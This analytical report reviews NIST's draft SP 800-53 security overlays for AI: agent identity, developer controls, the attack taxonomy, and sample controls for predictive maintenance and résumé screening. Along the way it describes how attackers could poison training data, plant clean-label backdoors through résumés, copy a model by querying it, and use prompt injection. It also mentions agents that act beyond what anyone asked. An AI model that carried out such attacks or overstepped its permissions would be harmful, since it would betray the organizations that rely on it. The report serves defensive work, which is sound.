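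### The agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is working on agents' identities in a separate project, which began in February 2026 with the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organizations might identify agents, how agents differ from other software that acts automatically, and which existing standards could apply to them.

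By May, NIST had listed five areas of interest:

- Identification would let a company's systems distinguish agents from people.
- Authorization concerns how an agent receives its permissions.
- Access delegation would link the agent to the user it works for.
- Logging would connect each action to an identity.
- Data-flow tracking would record where prompts and other inputs came from, so that a system could take this into account before it allowed an action.

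This kind of tracking could help with the false receipt in the expense example. If the payment system had a record that the claim of an exception came from the receipt, it could ignore the claim.

NIST wants to use existing standards where possible. These include OAuth, which lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password; OpenID Connect, which confirms who a user is; and SPIFFE, which gives identities to running programs. These standards may be enough for one agent that works for one employee, but they are less obviously suited to long chains of agents.

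In a blog post of 27 August 2026, NIST said that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST considers existing methods of delegating access sufficient for many uses of agents. Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST received more than 600 formal responses to the concept paper, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a description of a conference talk. The federal government itself needs such guidance. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, an official, said in August that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity.

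The identity project could make the agent overlay much easier to follow. An overlay can tell a company to limit an agent's permissions and record whom it works for. The project would show how to do this with actual products and standards, since NIST promises detailed resources for implementation. That will take time because the project is still at the planning stage. NIST will use public comments to help write a draft project description, according to the project's web page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. If the overlay comes out first, NIST may have to leave some of its advice on identity general and revise it later.

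### AI developers

The fifth overlay is for companies that develop AI models. NIST plans to base it on two of its documents, SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1, and to map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in both. SP 800-218A is mostly about attacks on the model and the process of building it, while AI 800-1 is mostly about people who use a model to harm others.

NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024. It extends the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's general guide to writing secure software, to generative AI and dual-use foundation models. Dual-use foundation models are large, general-purpose models that could also help people do serious harm, such as developing weapons or attacking computer networks. The framework's four groups of practices cover preparing the organization, protecting the software, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities.

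SP 800-218A adds tasks and recommendations for AI to these groups and gives each task a high, medium or low priority. For example, it recommends that developers check training data for signs of poisoning before using it, and protect the model's weights from unauthorized access and changes. The document covers developing a model, from gathering data to evaluation, and building the model into other software. It does not cover deploying or operating AI systems, so it offers no guidance on how a company should run the coding assistant described above.

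Draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, comes from the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. The institute issued a second draft in January 2025, and NIST's project page still listed the document as a draft in October 2026. It has seven objectives. Developers should:

1. anticipate how people might misuse a model;
2. plan how to manage that risk;
3. prevent theft of the model;
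4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. make sure they have managed the risk before they deploy the model;
6. watch for misuse after deployment and respond to it;
7. be suitably open about the risk.

A mapping would show a developer which SP 800-53 controls help carry out each practice. Many developers that sell to the government already have such controls and have had them assessed, so they could reuse some of the evidence from those assessments and concentrate on what is missing. NIST could build on the general framework, which already refers to related SP 800-53 controls for many of its tasks.

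Anyone who copies a model's weights, for example, can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. A developer might use AC-06 to limit who can read the weights, SC-28 (Protection of Information at Rest) to encrypt the stored files, SC-07(10) (Prevent Exfiltration) to stop large files leaving the network, and SI-07 to detect changes.

The overlay would be most useful if NIST used the text of the controls to address problems specific to model weights, as well as listing which controls apply. For example, encryption protects the stored weights, but the computers that run a model normally have to decrypt them first, and an attacker who controls one of those computers might copy them from its memory. Researchers may also need access to the weights for their work, so the developer has to decide how much access least privilege allows them.

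Misuse is much harder to map to the controls in SP 800-53, which protect a system and its information mainly against people who do something without permission. A paying customer who asks a model for help with a weapon may break the developer's rules without stealing anything, changing the model or stopping it from working. Penetration testing (CA-08) would show whether attackers can break into the system, but it wouldn't normally measure how much the model's answers help someone make a weapon.

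Controls for monitoring and incident response could help a developer detect and stop such customers. For measuring misuse, NIST would probably need to extend existing controls considerably or write new ones. It is at least open to new controls, since its outline for predictive AI invited suggestions for controls that are not yet in SP 800-53. NIST could also limit the mapping to the parts of AI 800-1 that concern security, especially the objective on model theft.

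### Products that need several overlays

Four of the overlays are defined by what the AI does, and the fifth by its intended readers, who are AI developers. Many products therefore fall under more than one overlay. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses generative AI to summarize documents, and a version that can also take actions for an employee would be an agent. A bank might use a predictive model to score loan applications, a generative model to write to the applicants, and an agent to request missing documents. If the bank also trained its own generative model, it would have reason to read the developer overlay too.

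NIST says in the concept paper, as quoted by DHInsights, that organizations can use the overlays "individually or in combination". In the outline for predictive AI, NIST adds that each overlay will have a distinct set of controls, applied to the risks of that type of AI. The same control can still appear in several overlays with different advice. AC-06, for example, might concern access to training data in one and an agent's tools in another.

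In most cases the bank could follow both pieces of advice, but overlays could conflict. An agent overlay might recommend keeping full records of prompts so that investigators can reconstruct what an agent did, while another overlay might recommend storing as little personal information as possible. The bank could not resolve this by following the stricter rule, because each is stricter in a different way. NIST has not yet explained how to combine the overlays, and the part of the outline on how to use them is still a placeholder.

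The division also makes it hard to see who is responsible for each control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, divides responsibility for agent security among developers, organizations that deploy agents, tool suppliers, users, and third parties such as the websites an agent visits. A company that only makes a tool for other companies' agents has no obvious overlay among NIST's five, although a flaw in its product could affect all its customers. NIST could deal with this by stating whether the deployer, the developer or the tool supplier should carry out each control.

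Others divide AI by how an organization obtains it. Information Security Buzz, for instance, separates standalone tools such as ChatGPT from AI built into other applications, where it places Microsoft 365 Copilot. This may be closer to how security teams think about purchases, because they can limit what employees paste into a separate chatbot but have less control over AI inside their email software. NIST instead sorts AI by type, which makes it easier to match controls to attacks because predictive models, generative models and agents are open to partly different ones.

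## How NIST chooses the controls for an overlay

NIST chooses the controls for each overlay by starting from the attacks on that type of AI. Pillitteri and Vassilev describe the method in four steps:

1. Identify the use case.
2. Assess the AI security risks that come with it.
3. Select SP 800-53 controls to manage those risks, and tailor them.
4. Find the gaps between these controls and the ones the organization already has.

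NIST can identify use cases, assess risks and tailor controls for a whole class of systems, but it can't do the gap analysis because it doesn't know which controls each organization has in place. For the predictive overlay, it instead assumes that organizations have already implemented every control in the moderate baseline.

By May 2026, NIST had reworded the gap analysis as a comparison between existing controls and the identified risks. It hasn't explained the change, which may be only a matter of phrasing, but the new version would find more gaps. An organization that compares two lists of controls will notice only the controls it lacks, while one that compares its controls with the risks may also find that an existing control doesn't address one of those risks.

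### What NIST assumes about the organization

Pillitteri and Vassilev assume that the organization has a security program that states how much risk it will accept (its risk tolerance). They also assume that it has selected and implemented controls and has a process for assessing and monitoring them. In May, NIST added that the organization should know SP 800-53 and the Risk Management Framework, NIST's general process for choosing, assessing and approving controls.

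In the January outline, NIST assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact, so the moderate baseline applies. It asked reviewers for other ways to decide which controls an organization already has.

The assumption keeps the overlay short. It also lets NIST list a control enhancement without its base control, on the grounds that the organization must already have the base as part of its ordinary IT. But the organization may not have it. For example, one of the enhancements NIST proposes for predictive AI is SI-19(06), Differential Privacy, which adds random noise so that results reveal little about any one person. The proposed list omits the base control, SI-19 (De-identification). SP 800-53B puts SI-19 only in the privacy baseline, so a company could have the whole moderate security baseline and still lack it.

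### The attack taxonomy and its IDs

A risk assessment normally covers a threat, the vulnerability it exploits, the likelihood of this happening and the impact if it does. Pillitteri and Vassilev name all four elements in their example for generative AI but don't rate the likelihood or impact of any risk. In May, NIST called its own assessment for predictive AI "notional". NIST could hardly assess the actual risk, because the likelihood of an attack depends on who would want to attack a particular organization.

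NIST can supply the threats, however, and it takes them from its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, numbered AI 100-2e2025. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the type of AI, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each attack has an ID that begins with NISTAML. Two digits give the group, and a third identifies the attack:

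| Group | What it covers | Predictive AI example | Generative AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.01 | Disrupting the service | .014 Energy-latency | .013 Data poisoning |
| NISTAML.02 | Making the system give wrong results | .022 Evasion | .024 Targeted poisoning |
| NISTAML.03 | Obtaining restricted information | .031 Model extraction | .035 Prompt extraction |
| NISTAML.04 | Getting around limits on harmful use | None | .018 Prompt injection |
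| NISTAML.05 | Attacking through the supply chain | .051 Model poisoning | .051 Model poisoning |

The taxonomy has 15 attack IDs for predictive AI and 13 for generative AI. Five are in both lists, so there are 23 in all.

The numbering is inconsistent for attacks that belong to more than one group. Prompt injection has a single ID but appears in four of the five groups, because an attacker can use it to disrupt a service, distort its answers, steal information or get around limits on misuse. Model poisoning has three IDs: .011 for disrupting the service, .026 for causing wrong results, and .051 for an attack through the supply chain. Readers must search for all three to find every control against model poisoning.

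An attacker's capabilities help show which attacks apply to a use case. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities for attacks on predictive AI, including control of some training data, control of the inputs to a working model, and query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see its answers.

In résumé screening, one of NIST's two predictive scenarios, the company updates its model after interviews and hires. Applicants write the résumés that the model screens, and some of those résumés later become training data. A group of applicants could therefore plant a trigger phrase in one year's résumés and use it the next, which are the two capabilities a backdoor attack usually needs. They couldn't choose the labels on the training data, because the company decides whom to hire. The closest match is the clean-label backdoor (NISTAML.021), which doesn't require control of the labels.

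### From an attack ID to a control

Once NIST has a list of attacks, it maps them and their known mitigations to SP 800-53 controls. It then checks which of those controls are in the moderate baseline and tailors the selected controls for the use case. In the outline, each sample control ends with the IDs of the attacks it concerns. For example, data poisoning (.013) appears under AC-06 (Least Privilege), presumably because limiting who can change the training data makes it harder to poison. A control can have several IDs, and the same ID can appear under several controls.

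NIST doesn't explain the individual matches in the outline, so readers can't tell how much protection it expects from each. A full draft may be clearer, since the diagram of the planned series in NIST's May slides includes a "risk to control mapping".

The generative AI example suggests that NIST begins with every attack in the relevant index. Pillitteri and Vassilev list 13 risks for an internal assistant, which match the taxonomy's 13 generative attack types one for one. They had not yet removed any risks unlikely in that setting or ranked the rest. An organization would need to do both before deciding where to spend its money.

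The November draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), is numbered SP 2400-102. NIST hasn't said that it will use the draft's index of attacks on agents for the agent overlay. It probably will, because it planned to map the whole series of overlays from the 2025 edition, which has less than a page specifically on agent security. NIST can also draw on more than 500 responses to CAISI's request for information on agent security.

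### NIST's model poisoning example

Pillitteri and Vassilev use model poisoning to illustrate how to select controls and look for gaps. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this attack is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a model together and send their updates to a central server, and in the supply chain, where a supplier may add malicious code to a model.

The example lists eleven controls and ends with dots, so NIST evidently didn't mean it to be complete. The last two columns below show whether SP 800-53B includes each control in the low and moderate baselines:

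| Control | How it could help | Low | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | Limits who can change the model | no | yes |
| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | Records the approved version of the system | yes | yes |
| CM-03 Configuration Change Control | Requires review and approval of changes | no | yes |
| SC-28 Protection of Information at Rest | Protects stored model files | no | yes |
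| SC-32 System Partitioning | Separates the model from other parts of the system | no | no |
| SI-03 Malicious Code Protection | Detects malicious code in files | yes | yes |
| SI-04 System Monitoring | Looks for signs of an attack | yes | yes |
| SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Detects unauthorized changes | no | yes |
| SI-07(01) Integrity Checks | Specifies when the checks run | no | yes |
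| SI-10 Information Input Validation | Rejects invalid inputs | no | yes |
| SR-03 Supply Chain Controls and Processes | Addresses weaknesses among suppliers | yes | yes |

Ten of the eleven controls are in the moderate baseline. The exception, SC-32, is not in any baseline, even the one for high-impact systems. An organization that only compared the lists would conclude that it had nothing left to consider except partitioning its system.

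Pillitteri and Vassilev note that organizations don't apply every control to every component. The gap analysis is meant to go further by identifying which AI risks the existing controls address and which they miss. But their example omits what would be most useful, because they don't do this analysis for any organization, and they list the general kinds of tailoring without tailoring any of the eleven controls.

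For example, suppose a factory downloads a free model for predicting pump failures, adapts it to its sensor data and retrains it every month. The factory has every control in the moderate baseline, but its security team set them up before the factory adopted the model.

- **AC-06.** Only three administrators can change the servers. However, the whole data team can overwrite the training data, and the programs that retrain the model share one powerful account.
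- **CM-03.** A manager approves every software release, but the monthly retraining replaces the model automatically, without anyone's approval.
- **SI-07.** The integrity checker covers the operating system and business software, but not the model file. Adding the file wouldn't be enough, because retraining changes it every month for legitimate reasons. The training pipeline (the series of programs that turns data into a finished model) would have to sign each new version so that the checker could recognize it.
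- **SI-10.** The software rejects sensor readings in the wrong format. A false reading in the right format still gets into the training data.
- **SR-03.** The purchasing department checks the suppliers it pays, but nobody paid for this model.
- **SI-03.** The malware scanner examines the downloaded file and may find malicious code in it. It can't find a backdoor in the model's weights, since those are numbers that look much like the weights of any other model.

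The factory could close most of these gaps by extending controls it already has to the training data, the pipeline and the model file. This would probably cost less than introducing new controls, and it supports NIST's case for building on SP 800-53. The malware scanner, however, already covers the model file and still misses the backdoor. The factory would need another way to test the model's behavior, and even that might not reveal an unknown trigger.

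The factory may not have broken any rules. NIST says in SP 800-53B that a baseline control may not apply to every component of a system, and it leaves organizations to decide where each control belongs. So the factory can truthfully claim to meet the moderate baseline. An overlay would be useful mainly if it named the AI components that each control should cover, as NIST has begun to do in its sample controls for predictive AI.

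A moderate-impact system may also lack some of the ten baseline controls. NIST identifies SI-07, SI-07(01) and SI-10 as supporting only integrity. If a system is moderate-impact because of confidentiality alone, its integrity rating is low, so the organization may remove all three if a risk assessment supports this and the removal does not weaken the protection of security-relevant information.

A résumé-screening system could plausibly qualify. The company using it might consider a leak of applicants' personal details serious but a few bad rankings minor. The company would then not be required to check the model for tampering, although NIST would have written the overlay assuming that it was. NIST could avoid this by telling users of the overlay to keep these controls for the model whatever the integrity rating.

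The baseline is also weak here because NIST didn't design it to deal with insiders. An employee on the data team who poisons a model already has permission to change it. Least privilege can reduce the number of people with that permission, but somebody has to train the model. The factory could require a second person to approve each new version, though that person would need a way to tell whether the model was sound.

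### Organizations below the moderate baseline

An organization that implements only the low baseline would have four of the eleven controls: CM-02, SI-03, SI-04 and SR-03. It would have a record of its approved configuration, but the baseline would not require least privilege, formal change control or integrity checks, which are some of the most useful protections for a model file.

Small organizations are the most likely to be in this position. The baselines assume that organizations have the staff and money to implement them, and NIST acknowledges in SP 800-53B that this may not be true of municipalities, first responders and small businesses. Such organizations can easily use AI that they didn't develop. For example, a town with a few IT staff might buy a model that predicts which water pipes will burst.

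The gap analysis would still work for the town, but it would produce a much longer list. The overlay might not show the whole list, because NIST intends to include only the controls that need specific treatment for AI. The town would also have to compare its controls with the moderate baseline.

In NIST's proposed format, each entry shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline and gives any assumptions behind it, so the town could at least see which of the listed controls NIST expects it to have. It could then apply the missing ones to the model first. Checking one model file for unauthorized changes is much less work than adding integrity checks to every system the town owns. NIST hasn't said whether it would accept this use of the overlay, but it does say that organizations should apply the controls as needed.

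High-impact systems cause less difficulty. They have the ten controls from the example and some stronger ones, such as SI-07(05), an automated response to integrity violations. The main drawback for their owners would be reading advice about enhancements they already have.

### Attacks with no matching control

The outline's 11 sample controls together cite 10 of the 15 IDs for attacks on predictive AI. The five missing IDs include the one for clean-label backdoors, the attack that seemed to fit résumé screening. NIST's list is unfinished, so the omission may be temporary.

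If the catalogue contains nothing suitable for an attack, NIST can write a new control or enhancement. An organization that can't wait could add its own safeguard. SP 800-53B lets organizations look outside the catalogue for compensating controls to replace baseline ones, but that rule doesn't cover attacks for which the baseline never had a control. Otherwise, the organization could change how it uses the AI or accept the risk.

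A control that matches an attack only in name could do more harm than an obvious gap. SP 800-53 has an enhancement called Injection Prevention, SI-10(06), which sounds relevant to prompt injection. Programmers usually prevent injection attacks on databases by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can't run data as commands. But a language model receives its instructions and the text it works on in the same prompt, and it has no equally reliable way to separate them.

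NIST hasn't matched SI-10(06) to prompt injection in any published overlay material. If it did without further explanation, an organization could implement the enhancement for its databases, see the attack ID beside it, and conclude that its chatbot was safe. An ID shows that a control is relevant to an attack but not how well it works. NIST could add a sentence to each match saying whether the control prevents the attack, detects it, or only limits the damage.

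### Risks that are not attacks

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes ordinary cyberattacks, such as breaking into the server that runs a model, which existing cybersecurity taxonomies cover. The moderate baseline should deal with many of these attacks. The taxonomy also excludes failures that happen without an attacker, such as inaccuracy caused by a design flaw, and it's less clear where these fit into NIST's method.

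Drift is one example. If the factory replaces its old pumps, a model trained on them may begin to miss failures. Nobody has attacked the model, so no attack ID applies. NIST's sample text for CM-04 (Impact Analyses) mentions drift and bias, but the only ID it gives is for evasion. NIST can evidently add such risks by hand, but someone who chose controls by searching for attack IDs could not search for drift.

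The taxonomy has a group for misuse but none for malfunctions or unintended actions, and agents make this omission more serious. The incidents in the October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA involve no attacker, so no attack ID can describe them. In its announcement of the workshop report on AI incidents, NIST distinguishes attacks on AI systems from harm caused by misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

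NIST could address these risks within SP 800-53, which has controls for failures as well as attacks. NIST has already proposed one of the failure controls, SI-17 (Fail-Safe Procedures), for the predictive overlay. It could add a list of failures to the risk assessment and map them to controls, as it does with attacks.

Some controls chosen to stop attacks would also help when no attacker is involved. An agent without permission to delete a database can't delete it, whether by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. Monitoring is less certain to help, because a system that looks for stolen passwords or unfamiliar logins could easily miss an agent that signs in with its own account and then does something nobody asked for.

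## The draft controls for predictive AI

The 12-page annotated outline is still the only overlay text NIST has published. It describes two scenarios, proposes a format for the controls, fills in that format for 11 samples, and lists others NIST may add. NIST offers the samples only to illustrate the level of detail it intends. Because the list is unfinished, the absence of a control means little, but the samples do show where NIST puts its advice about AI and how carefully it matches controls to attacks.

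### Maintenance and recruitment

The first scenario is predictive maintenance. A model analyzes data from sensors or continuous monitoring to predict which equipment will fail, and software then issues work orders for repairs. The organization updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed.

In the second scenario, a model scans résumés, predicts how well each candidate would do, and does the first round of screening. The organization updates the model after both successful and unsuccessful interviews and hires. Each scenario covers both a model on the organization's own computers and one in another company's cloud.

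NIST has dropped the concept paper's scenario on detecting malicious activity. This is a loss because many of the real attacks that Vassilev and colleagues describe targeted systems that do this, including Gmail's spam filter, a commercial phishing detector and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal.

They also describe an attack that could carry over to predictive maintenance. Some industrial plants use machine learning to detect cyberattacks and retrain the detector on recent sensor data, because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so the detector later misses a real attack. A maintenance model trained on the same kind of data might learn to treat the signs of a failing pump as normal.

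The recruitment model also has a problem that doesn't involve an attacker. It learns from interviews and hires, but the company never finds out how the candidates the model screened out would have done, so retraining can't correct the model when it has wrongly rejected someone.

### The format of an entry

NIST assigns each control to one or more of the three lifecycle stages. For the recruitment model, training means learning from past résumés and hiring results, deployment means scoring new applicants, and maintenance includes retraining. NIST labels a control "continuous" if it applies throughout the lifecycle.

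Each entry gives the control's identifier and name, whether it is in the moderate baseline, the stages it applies to, any assumptions, the tailoring, and the IDs of relevant attacks. The format allows five kinds of tailoring:

- recommended values for organization-defined parameters
- changes to the control's required wording
- changes to the discussion, including advice on where the model runs and what data it uses
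- additional related controls
- further references.

The 11 samples use very little of this:

| Control | In moderate baseline | Lifecycle stage | What NIST tailored | Attack IDs (NISTAML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06 Least Privilege | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .011, .013 |
| CM-02 Baseline Configuration | yes | Training, maintenance | Discussion | .024, .026 |
| CM-04 Impact Analyses | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .022 |
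| RA-05 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning | yes | Continuous | One parameter and discussion | .024, .026 |
| SA-11(02) Threat Modeling and Vulnerability Analyses | no | Training, deployment | Discussion | .013, .022, .05, .051 |
| SA-15(01) Quality Metrics | no | Training, deployment | Discussion | .022 |
| SA-15(08) Reuse of Threat and Vulnerability Information | no | All three | Discussion | .022 |
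| SC-05(03) Detection and Monitoring (denial of service) | no | Deployment, maintenance | Discussion | .031 |
| SC-07(10) Prevent Exfiltration | no | Deployment, maintenance | Discussion | .03, .031, .032, .033, .034 |
| SI-03(08) Detect Unauthorized Commands | no | Continuous | Discussion | .026 |
| SI-04(02) Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis | yes | Continuous | Discussion | .031 |

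Five of the 11 controls are in the moderate baseline. NIST sets a parameter value only for RA-05 and doesn't change the required wording of any control.

The scenarios have so far had no visible effect on the text of the controls. None of the entries mentions sensors or résumés, and none of the discussions explains what to do differently when another company hosts the model.

Suppose a company receives 2,000 job applications a month. A model scores each résumé, recruiters interview the highest-scoring candidates, and every three months a program retrains the model on the results.

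### Least Privilege (AC-06)

In the outline, NIST applies least privilege to services, AI agents, models and training pipelines as well as people. It suggests separate identities for the training pipeline, the service that makes predictions and the software that monitors the model. Each service account would have access only to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

The company could therefore give its retraining, scoring and monitoring programs separate accounts. The retraining program could read old résumés and interview results and produce a new model, but not put it into service. The scoring program could read the model and the incoming résumés but change neither. The monitoring program could only read logs. If an attacker took over the scoring program with a malicious résumé file, they still could not change the model.

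These limits wouldn't stop a recruiter from favoring graduates of one college by entering better interview results for them, because entering results is part of a recruiter's job. The model treats those results as the right answers.

### Impact Analyses (CM-04)

Under CM-04, an organization analyzes how a change could affect security and privacy before making it. NIST warns that a minor configuration change can greatly alter a predictive model's behavior and introduce bias, drift or errors. It extends the analysis to machine learning frameworks, libraries, the data pipeline and the model's behavior.

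Suppose the company updates the library that turns PDF files into text, and the new version scrambles résumés with two columns. The model hasn't changed, but it now gives those applicants lower scores. A conventional analysis might cover only the two security flaws that the update fixes. The company would be more likely to catch the problem if it scored 500 old résumés using both versions of the library and looked into any large differences.

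It's unclear whether routine retraining counts as a change under CM-04. It should, since retraining directly alters the model's behavior, and NIST's discussion of CM-02 includes "dynamic models" in the configuration that an organization tracks. But CM-04's list of things to analyze doesn't explicitly mention retrained models, so a company could analyze every software update and still deploy each retrained model without analyzing it.

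### Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning (RA-05)

NIST advises organizations to adapt their scanning to components that ordinary IT systems may lack, such as machine learning frameworks, specialized libraries that change often, and model files. It also specifies when to scan, which the underlying control leaves open. Organizations would scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals they choose based on a risk assessment.

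The advice on libraries suits the recruitment system well. The system accepts files from strangers, so a flaw in its PDF library could let an attacker run code on the company's server. A scanner can recognize a version of the library with a known flaw. The advice on model files is less useful because NIST doesn't explain what to look for in them. If another company hosts the model, the recruiter's employer may have to rely on the host's reports.

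The timing is also less strict than it appears, because the company decides which changes are significant and how long the intervals are. RA-05 has two more blanks, one for how quickly to fix vulnerabilities and one for whom to tell about them, and the outline leaves both open. The deadline for fixes needs some thought for AI, since thirty days may be ample for installing a patch but too short for finding bad training data, removing it and testing a new model.

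### Prevent Exfiltration (SC-07(10))

Exfiltration is the unauthorized removal of information from a system. An organization might look for it with tools that monitor outgoing traffic for large transfers or confidential files. NIST assumes that ordinary IT methods may be enough during training. Once the model is in use, NIST also wants protection against the loss of its algorithms, data structures and training data through use of the application.

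It is much harder to detect someone copying a model by querying it. Suppose the company lets a recruitment agency submit résumés and see their scores. Someone at the agency could submit thousands of invented résumés and train a second model to give similar scores. The agency could then use the copy to rewrite its clients' résumés until they scored well. A tool at the edge of the company's network would detect only the usual traffic of résumés coming in and scores going out.

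Limiting the number of queries or looking for suspicious ones would make the copying harder. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both measures.

NIST also recommends testing for exfiltration, including for places where an attacker could introduce data that makes the model reveal more. It supports this with a quotation from the taxonomy's generative AI chapter. In that chapter, "seeding" means giving a language model part of a text so that it supplies the rest from memory, which a model that only scores résumés can't do.

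The recommendation itself is reasonable, and the taxonomy's chapter on predictive AI has better support for it. In it, Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning can help an attacker infer general facts about the training data, such as what share of the people in it have a sensitive characteristic.

### Automated monitoring (SI-04(02))

Under SI-04(02), an organization uses automated tools to analyze events in near real time. NIST wants these tools to track the use of training data and algorithms, and all activity of the deployed model. They would identify poisoning and evasion attempts, flag unusual activity that might be an attempt to extract information, and alert the right staff.

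The company could watch for a run of résumés with the same odd phrase, a jump in the average score, or an account that submits far more résumés than others. A single manipulated résumé is harder to find, partly because honest applicants also tailor theirs to the job. Suppose five of the month's 2,000 résumés are manipulated. A detector that catches four of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones will produce about 24 alerts, about 20 of them false.

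Recruiters could check 24 résumés by hand. At a job site with two million applications, the same detector would produce about 24,000 alerts. NIST leaves alert thresholds to the organization and doesn't suggest how to set them.

### The other six samples

For CM-02, NIST advises organizations to include AI components in the approved configuration they keep on record. These components include machine learning libraries, the model's design, data pipeline settings, and the computing environment. The recruitment company could then tell which model scored a given applicant and which data that model learned from, if it kept the old records.

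Three of the samples concern developers:

- **SA-11(02).** Developers keep their understanding of threats up to date and track vulnerabilities in the model, datasets and tools.
- **SA-15(01).** They set quality metrics, which can include resilience against known attacks. NIST doesn't expect organizations to deploy models that fall short. The recruitment company might require, for example, that adding a list of fashionable keywords to a résumé hardly changes its score.
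- **SA-15(08).** They use lessons from existing predictive systems when they build new ones.

NIST assumes the methods are the same whether the organization, a separate team or an outside vendor builds the model. If the recruitment company buys its model, it still has to persuade the vendor to do the threat modeling and share the results, and a small customer may not have much influence.

SI-03(08) covers detecting unauthorized commands. NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands, much as programmers check for attempts to inject commands into a database. It considers even failed attempts worth detecting, because the system's response can help an attacker plan the next one. This check would be useful for the software that opens résumés, but it wouldn't protect the model from a misleading résumé that contains no commands.

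SC-05(03) covers denial of service, in which an attacker makes a system unavailable, often by overloading it. NIST recommends monitoring for activity outside known limits and for inputs that reduce the system's performance. It also warns that a model can overload its own system by updating itself without limit.

### Checking the attack IDs

The attack IDs fit their controls unevenly:

| Control | Attacks NIST cites | How well they fit |
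|---|---|---|
| AC-06 | Model poisoning, data poisoning | Well, though access limits also help against targeted poisoning (.024) |
| CM-02 | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning | Well for model poisoning, since a record of the approved model helps to expose a replacement |
| CM-04 | Evasion | Poorly, since the discussion is about changes the organization makes itself |
| RA-05 | Targeted poisoning, model poisoning | Partly, since scans can find flawed software but not misleading training data |
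| SA-11(02) | Data poisoning, evasion, supply chain attacks | Well, since threat modeling can cover all of them |
| SA-15(01) | Evasion | Well, though metrics can also reveal poisoning that lowers accuracy (.013) |
| SA-15(08) | Evasion | Partly, since past lessons would help against any attack |
| SC-05(03) | Model extraction | Poorly |
| SC-07(10) | All four privacy attacks | Well as a list of threats, but the control may not stop them |
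| SI-03(08) | Model poisoning | Partly, since most of the discussion is about leaks and commands |
| SI-04(02) | Model extraction | Incompletely, since the discussion also names poisoning and evasion |

The attack ID that NIST lists for SC-05(03), a denial-of-service control, looks like a mistake. It is NISTAML.031, model extraction, in which the attacker needs the model to keep answering queries, whereas a denial-of-service attacker wants it to stop. The obvious match is NISTAML.014, the energy-latency attack, in which an attacker sends inputs that take the model unusually long to process. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this attack requires only the ability to query the model, while the other attacks on the availability of predictive AI require control of the training data or the model. NIST doesn't cite NISTAML.014 for any of the 11 controls.

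NIST should add .014 even if it keeps .031. A possible defense of .031 is that the discussion mentions "uncontrolled queries", and copying a model can take a great many queries, so a tool that monitors for overload might happen to detect the attempt. But an attacker could spread the queries over several months without straining the system.

Such errors matter because organizations may use the IDs to look up controls. A company looking up energy-latency attacks would find nothing, although SC-05(03) is relevant. The IDs under AC-06 also contain an extra space, so a search for "NISTAML.013" would find SA-11(02) but miss AC-06.

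### What an assessor would check

Assessors test a control's required wording, not its discussion, so the overlay would not change what AC-06, CM-02, CM-04 and SI-04(02) require of an organization with the moderate baseline.

RA-05 would change slightly. If the recruitment company treated a retrained model as a significant change and put one into service on 1 April, an assessor could ask for a scan from around that date. But the scan might cover only the servers, because NIST mentions the model in the parameter value for how often to scan, and the scope of the scan is still "the system and hosted applications".

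Adopting the six samples outside the baseline would have more effect, because it would add requirements. Under SC-05(03), for instance, the company would have to monitor for denial-of-service attacks. It could probably do so by watching disk space, memory and processor time, the resources NIST mentions in the catalogue, without monitoring the model.

NIST could have prevented this without rewriting the control. SC-05(03) has a blank for the resources to monitor, which NIST could fill with the processors that run the model and the queue of résumés waiting for a score. SC-07(10) also has a blank for how often to test for exfiltration, but NIST puts its advice on frequency in the discussion instead.

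Still, the discussion can affect an assessment when the requirement is broad. AC-06 already applies to processes acting for users, which would include the retraining program. An assessor who had read NIST's advice would know to ask which account that program uses, and could object if the account had access to every database in the company. The advice has less effect on SI-04(02), which requires automated tools that analyze events. The company's existing network monitoring may meet that requirement even if it can't detect poisoning or evasion.

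NIST has some reason not to make the wording more specific, since a requirement written precisely for systems that process résumés might not suit systems that process sensor data. But under the current wording, two companies could both meet the requirement while giving their models very different protection.

The format lets NIST change the wording in a full draft. CM-04, for example, could require an organization to compare the old and new models on a fixed set of cases before deploying the new one. An assessor could then ask to see the results.

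### The 48 further candidates

After the samples, NIST lists 48 more items that it proposes to include (29 base controls and 19 enhancements), which would bring the total to 59. The System and Information Integrity family has the most, with 14. NIST gives only the names of these 48 items, without tailoring, lifecycle stages or attack IDs.

Seven of these controls also appeared in NIST's 2025 example for model poisoning. NIST doesn't explain why two others from that example, SR-03 (Supply Chain Controls and Processes) and SI-07(01) (Integrity Checks), are in neither the samples nor the new list.

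Some of the candidate controls don't seem specific to AI. PE-09(02) concerns automatic voltage controls and PE-14(02) concerns alarms for conditions such as temperature, which any data center might need. Others suit only one scenario, such as PT-04 (Consent), which is relevant to the job applicant scenario but has little relevance to the pump scenario. It would help if NIST marked which controls belong to which scenario.

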